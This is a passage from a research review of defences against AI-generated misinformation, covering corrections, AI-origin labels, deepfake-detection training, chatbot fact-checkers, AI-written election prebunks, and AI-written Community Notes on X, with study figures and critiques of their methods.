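Spearing and colleagues published the figures of 0.25 and 0.36, and the others are estimates from their test statistics. Estimated the same way, the article's influence in the second experiment was about 0.85, so the correction undid roughly two-fifths of it and the combination about three-quarters. The remaining difference from the control group was not statistically significant, so Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the influence, but a modest influence could have remained.

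The correction is the only defence with clear support when used alone, though its effect did not differ significantly from that of discrediting AI in advance (p = 0.41). Discrediting AI lowered people's general trust in it in both experiments, but they may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument. The article was also about equally influential whether its byline named ChatGPT or a person.

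*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a follow-up with 400 people, used an article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. This time, discrediting AI in advance reduced the article's influence, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither version eliminated it.

Neither study tested an accurate AI article, so the results don't show whether discrediting AI also makes people reject true information. Spearing and colleagues don't compare results by party, although tax cuts are a partisan issue. They cite earlier research in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a story that suited their politics, but made Republicans doubt one that didn't suit theirs.

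### What "AI-generated" labels do to true content

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied whether a claim was false separately from whether its image was made by AI, in an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, divided equally among true claims with real photographs, true claims with AI images, false claims with real photographs and false claims with AI images. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels on the AI images, others saw labeling that was wrong for a third of the images, and a control group saw no labels.

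Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Sensitivity (d') was slightly lower with labels (0.41) than in the control group (0.47; p = 0.046), and response bias did not change. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, much like the implied truth effect of fact-check labels.

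Whether such a label helps therefore depends on how much AI content is false. Suppose a label leads readers to reject an extra 3% of both the true and the false posts that carry it. If 90 of 100 labelled posts are false, readers reject 2.7 more false posts and 0.3 more true ones. If only 20 are false, they reject 0.6 more false posts and 2.4 more true ones.

Labels on text can have a similar drawback. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. Adding a notice that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The label did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read about generative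 AI, so it may shrink as AI-written text becomes familiar.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which labels about harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels about AI origin alone. The AI-origin labels had little effect on people's intentions to engage with posts.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided clearly partisan posts, so their experiment cannot show whether labels affect the parties differently. This matters because Republican-affiliated groups made most of the AI ads in the midterms. A labeling rule that applied equally to both parties would still have put most of the labels on Republican ads, including accurate ones.

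### Training people to spot deepfakes

The most encouraging training results come from *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons on AI images: written tips, the same tips with example images, a game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how AI makes images. The lessons improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images.

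That pattern indicates better sensitivity, not just more suspicion, whereas some earlier lessons had also made people reject more real images.

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, told 110 people whether each of their judgements of real and deepfake videos was right. When participants judged the same videos again, their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. They missed fewer fakes without mislabelling more real videos as fake. But participants had already been given the answers and may have remembered some of them, so the study does not show that feedback helps with new deepfakes.

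*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which brief training or feedback produced only modest gains. Any gains may also become outdated, because teaching people to look for visible flaws helps only if they can see them, and viewers found almost none in clips from the hardest generator in DF26. There is little evidence on whether training works across political parties. Hashmi and colleagues, for instance, recorded participants' age, gender, language background and computing skills, but not their politics.

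### Which defences can keep up with cheap falsehoods

Fact-checks, warning labels and Community Notes all require someone to examine each claim. If fact-checkers can handle 50 claims a day and the number of new false claims rises from 200 to 2,000 a day, their coverage falls from 25% to 2.5%. In practice the problem may be smaller, because one fact-check can answer a thousand reworded copies of a rumour if the platform recognises them, and checkers can concentrate on the few posts that reach many people.

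Accuracy prompts, lessons about manipulation and media-literacy courses don't take more work as falsehoods multiply, but they depend on what people can work out for themselves, which may be very little when a fake video looks real. Advice to look up who else is reporting a story should remain useful longer than advice to look for visual flaws, although AI can also fill websites with false confirmation. So far there is only tentative evidence that the playbook briefing, which researchers tested on AI-written claims, improves people's judgement.

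To apply AI labels, someone has to establish how each item was made, but not whether its claims are true. Automatic detection is unreliable. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on DF26, and the best had an AUC of only 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Platforms can also read information that AI tools attach to a file, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes it. They suggest also certifying authentic material, as YouTube does when a file's data confirm that a camera recorded the video.

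Prebunking a particular rumour is also labour-intensive. The message has to explain the false claim clearly without making it persuasive, and Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* notes that a human expert has traditionally done this for each new rumour. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but it can now write these messages quickly too, which could reduce the work of answering them.

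## AI as the fact-checker

Many people already ask AI to check claims. Between March and September 2025, X users sent almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Perplexity and Grok, two AI chatbots that reply to posts on the platform. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* takes this estimate from a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. Some requests were jokes, but the monthly total was still about three or four times the number of Community Notes that people write. AI systems also write prebunks and, since September 2025, a growing share of Community Notes.

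### Chatbots that discuss a claim

Two experiments from 2024 had different results. In one, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot replied with evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). Later analyses found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

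In the other experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's answers about news headlines, which did not generally help them tell true headlines from false ones. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) report in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. ChatGPT had no web search, and participants saw screenshots of its answers instead of talking to it.

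He and colleagues tested two chatbots that could search the web in two experiments with 705 Americans. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers gave one a left-leaning persona and sources such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other a right-leaning persona and sources such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. Half of the headlines were false, and the set was balanced between the parties. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

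The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment's result before the second's.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

People followed wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, so the benefit depends on how often the chatbot is right. These chatbots correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. If a chatbot labelled 85% of true headlines correctly and called the rest false, it would raise average trust in true headlines by 0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.65 points, based on the first experiment's figures. A chatbot that was right half the time would have almost no average effect. This could partly explain why ChatGPT's answers did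 not help in 2024.

No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. He and colleagues also measured trust straight after each conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes last.

The chatbots' politics mattered surprisingly little. Most participants noticed the slant, but a correct verdict lowered trust in false headlines whichever side the chatbot seemed to be on. The exception was true headlines far from the participant's own politics. He and colleagues measured political distance in steps on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, their coefficients imply that each extra step between the participant and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by:

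0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between the participant and the headline)

When a headline is four steps from the reader's politics, each additional step between the reader and the chatbot reduces the gain in trust by 0.105 points, so a chatbot three steps more distant would raise trust by about 0.3 points less. A conservative reading a true story that suits Democrats would therefore probably gain more trust in it from a moderate chatbot than from a left-wing one. The second experiment showed no such reduction, but most of its participants had chosen a chatbot on their own side.

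When people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People who choose a chatbot for its politics are also exposed to its mistakes, and the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate. In the second experiment, even after a correct verdict, conservatives trusted true headlines somewhat less than liberals did.

Both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which probably helped keep them accurate. The experiments therefore show that people will accept a correct answer from a chatbot that leans the other way. They do not show what happens when a chatbot's politics lead it to a wrong answer. This limitation matters for Grok, because He and colleagues note that its makers configured it to be "not woke". They also cite early evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose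 Grok over Perplexity.

### What people can do without the chatbot

A chatbot, like any fact-check, may correct a belief without teaching people to judge the next claim. To test this, Rani and colleagues followed 67 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for a month. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged four new items on their own.

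People were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone after using it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

The evidence for that warning is weak. No control group did the same tasks without AI, so the decline could be due to boredom, or to fatigue, since the unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. In week two it was slightly higher than in the first session.

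The items may also have differed in difficulty. The study used only 49, and participants judged different ones in each session. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between items. Nearly all of the decline was on fakes. The published trend implies a fall of about 26 points on fakes over the month, compared with 3 points on real items. If people had just become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items too. The pattern fits a loss of ability, but it could also appear if the last set of fakes happened to be more convincing.

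The sample was also small. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Together, the 67 who remained made at most 268 unaided judgements of new items per session.

The 21-point gain is more certain, but the test favoured the chatbot because the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that their system had misjudged before the study began. In daily use, no one removes the questions a chatbot gets wrong.

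Rani and colleagues found no sign that a month of chatbot conversations builds skill, whereas the pupils in Bihar were still better at judging unfamiliar political stories four months after their course. Guiding questions from the chatbot may help. People who were asked them tended to do better on fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they tended to be slightly less accurate during the conversation. The researchers examined many conversational strategies, so this correlation could easily be due to chance. A larger trial could compare a chatbot that asks questions with one that gives answers, and include a group with no AI.

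### Prebunks written by AI

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested whether AI could write effective prebunks against particular rumours. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumour about voter fraud, along with official facts about election security. They revised their instructions until the model's prebunk needed no edits, then used the same instructions for four other election rumours.

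In an August 2024 study, 4,293 registered US voters read either a prebunk about one rumour or an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a lightly edited Breitbart article promoting the rumour. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 with it. The prebunk therefore worked mainly by stopping the Breitbart article from persuading people, and hardly reduced their existing belief.

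A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still statistically significant. The prebunk also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.19 points at first, but this gain was no longer significant after a week.

The prebunks reduced belief among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and the effects did not differ significantly by party. But Republicans began with an average belief of about 7.3, compared with 2.6 among Democrats, so an effect of about half a point leaves most of that gap. Without a prebunk, the Breitbart articles raised belief by 0.25 points among Republicans and 0.70 among Democrats.

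Results also varied by rumour. An article alleging fraud in voter registration lists raised belief by 1.01 points without a prebunk, but by only 0.05 with one. The prebunk had no clear effect on belief in the "blue shift" rumour, which treats late changes in vote totals as evidence of fraud, but the article promoting that rumour had not persuaded people in the first place.

Linegar and colleagues report that prebunks written entirely by AI worked as well as those that humans had helped refine. This comparison is weak because the human review covered only the voter-fraud rumour, so it compares different rumours as well as different ways of writing. The experiment also had no prebunks written entirely by people. The study has since appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that the researchers still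 consider human experts essential for developing and refining the messages.

The worry that readers will become suspicious of true and false claims alike is smaller here than with the prebunking games, because the prebunks also increased confidence in true facts about elections. But those facts tend to support the same conclusion as the prebunks, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would also dismiss a well-founded report of a problem at a polling station.

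A follow-up study, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), compared articles with chatbots that presented the same material. It tested 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election and questioned 4,385 of them again afterwards. Across both formats, prebunking lowered belief in the targeted rumours by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points after the election. It also lowered belief in election rumours on a topic the prebunk had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 points after the election. People may have learned something general about election security, or they may have become more doubtful of any allegation about elections.

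The follow-up found no clear advantage for chatbots in reducing belief in rumours, but it could not have detected a modest one. The article groups had only 624 people, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot groups, so the margin of error on the difference between formats is roughly 0.33 points, as large as the overall effect. Until someone runs a more balanced comparison, articles are the sensible choice for reducing belief in rumours because they cost less.

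A short message about how officials count votes raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points before the election, but the effect was not statistically significant afterwards. By then Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen by about a full point relative to Democrats'. The result of an election can evidently change people's trust in it much more than a message like this.

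### How raters judge AI notes on X

X labels Community Notes written by AI, and people rate them through the usual bridging system. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one if it did. The AI wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts.

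The table shows the average ratings implied by one of their models, where 0 is not helpful and 1 is helpful.

| Raters | Notes by people | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. In the model that compares three political groups, the preference is clear among left-leaning and neutral raters but very small among right-leaning raters. Their main model, which places raters on a continuous scale, implies that people far enough to the right rated AI notes lower than human ones.

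The overall preference for AI notes was also modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased. The AI's advantage was greatest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker attribute this to its lack of tools such as reverse image search.

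These ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy. Among people who did not find a note fully helpful, 24.0% called the AI notes incorrect and 22.6% called the human notes incorrect, which was not a significant difference. They were more likely to say an AI note was not needed (36.6%, against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

### Why X displayed fewer of the AI notes

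Although raters preferred the AI notes, X displayed only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. An AI writer can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it as potentially misleading, whereas a person can write a note right away. On posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible to raters for longer, so the human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes had 22. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, so a good note can miss the threshold for display.

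To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. On these scores, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes qualified for display, but the difference was not significant. The study is good evidence that many raters like AI notes, but it does not show that X would display more of them if they arrived earlier.

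The R Street Institute found a very different pattern in data from September 2025 to March 2026, with X displaying 18.0% of Community Notes written by AI accounts and 8.9% of those written by people. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. R Street attributes the gap to the AI accounts writing better notes.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference between how often X displays AI and human notes. AI writers work on posts that many users have already flagged, while people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see. In Li and Bakker's data, where the human and AI notes were on the same posts, X displayed 18.0% of the human notes, the same rate R Street found for AI notes. This comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different periods and AI writers.

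AI notes can be useful even if they are no better than human ones, because they reach posts that people miss. Nearly half of the posts in Li and Bakker's study (783 of 1,597) had no human note in the data. R Street also found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable as AI notes increased, with no clear sign that AI was driving people away. However, He and colleagues cite early research that associates the launch of the Grok and Perplexity chatbots with less use of Community Notes.

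### The growing share of AI notes

AI's share of the Community Notes that X displays has grown quickly. An early Tow Center analysis, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By November 2025, one of them was the most prolific contributor, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). R Street found that AI wrote 13.9% of the notes displayed over the seven months it studied. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

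Indicator described the people behind the AI writers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated Community Notes. X introduced Community Notes as a way for users to check posts, but the system now depends heavily on notes from X's own software.

X has made some of this public. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI note writer whose code and instructions the team has published. Outsiders can study AI notes only because X also publishes its notes and ratings. Miller and colleagues conclude from data for June 2026 that AI notes complement human ones, but they were evaluating their own system.

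### Speed, shared errors and a single owner

AI can draft a note almost immediately, but this does not yet put corrections on posts much faster. R Street found that raters reached a verdict a median of 6.0 hours after an AI note was written, compared with 6.3 hours for a human note. More than 70% of both AI and human notes still lacked enough ratings or agreement across political lines. Adding more AI writers will not solve this, because their notes compete for the same raters. Chatbots answer immediately, but only for people who think to ask them.

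Finding the facts can be slow too. DiResta built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 midterms and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, the AI often can't read the post and has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the information elsewhere. Some rumours turn out to be true, and someone with local knowledge has to investigate them first. The official web page that supplied the facts for the 2024 prebunks is no longer available.

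AI writers still depend on professional fact-checkers. R Street found that AI writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and AFP, so they too would lose sources if platforms stopped paying fact-checkers.

AI checkers may also all make the same mistake. Suppose five people each have a 10% chance of misjudging a claim, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are wrong is about 0.9%. If five AI accounts have the same 10% error rate but rely on one model and always make the same errors, that chance is 10%. Human raters provide some protection, but they may not be fully independent of AI. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of the notes written by people cited Grok as a source.

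X's control over the leading AI writers creates a different problem. Bridging cannot correct for which posts writers check or skip, whether the writers are people or AI. Elon Musk, who owns X, promoted several of the false election claims in NewsGuard's October audit, so X has a conflict of interest if its software also decides which posts need a note. This is a reason for concern, not evidence that X has skewed the selection. Researchers could test for skew by giving independent AI writers the same flagged posts as X's writers and comparing which ones each group skips.
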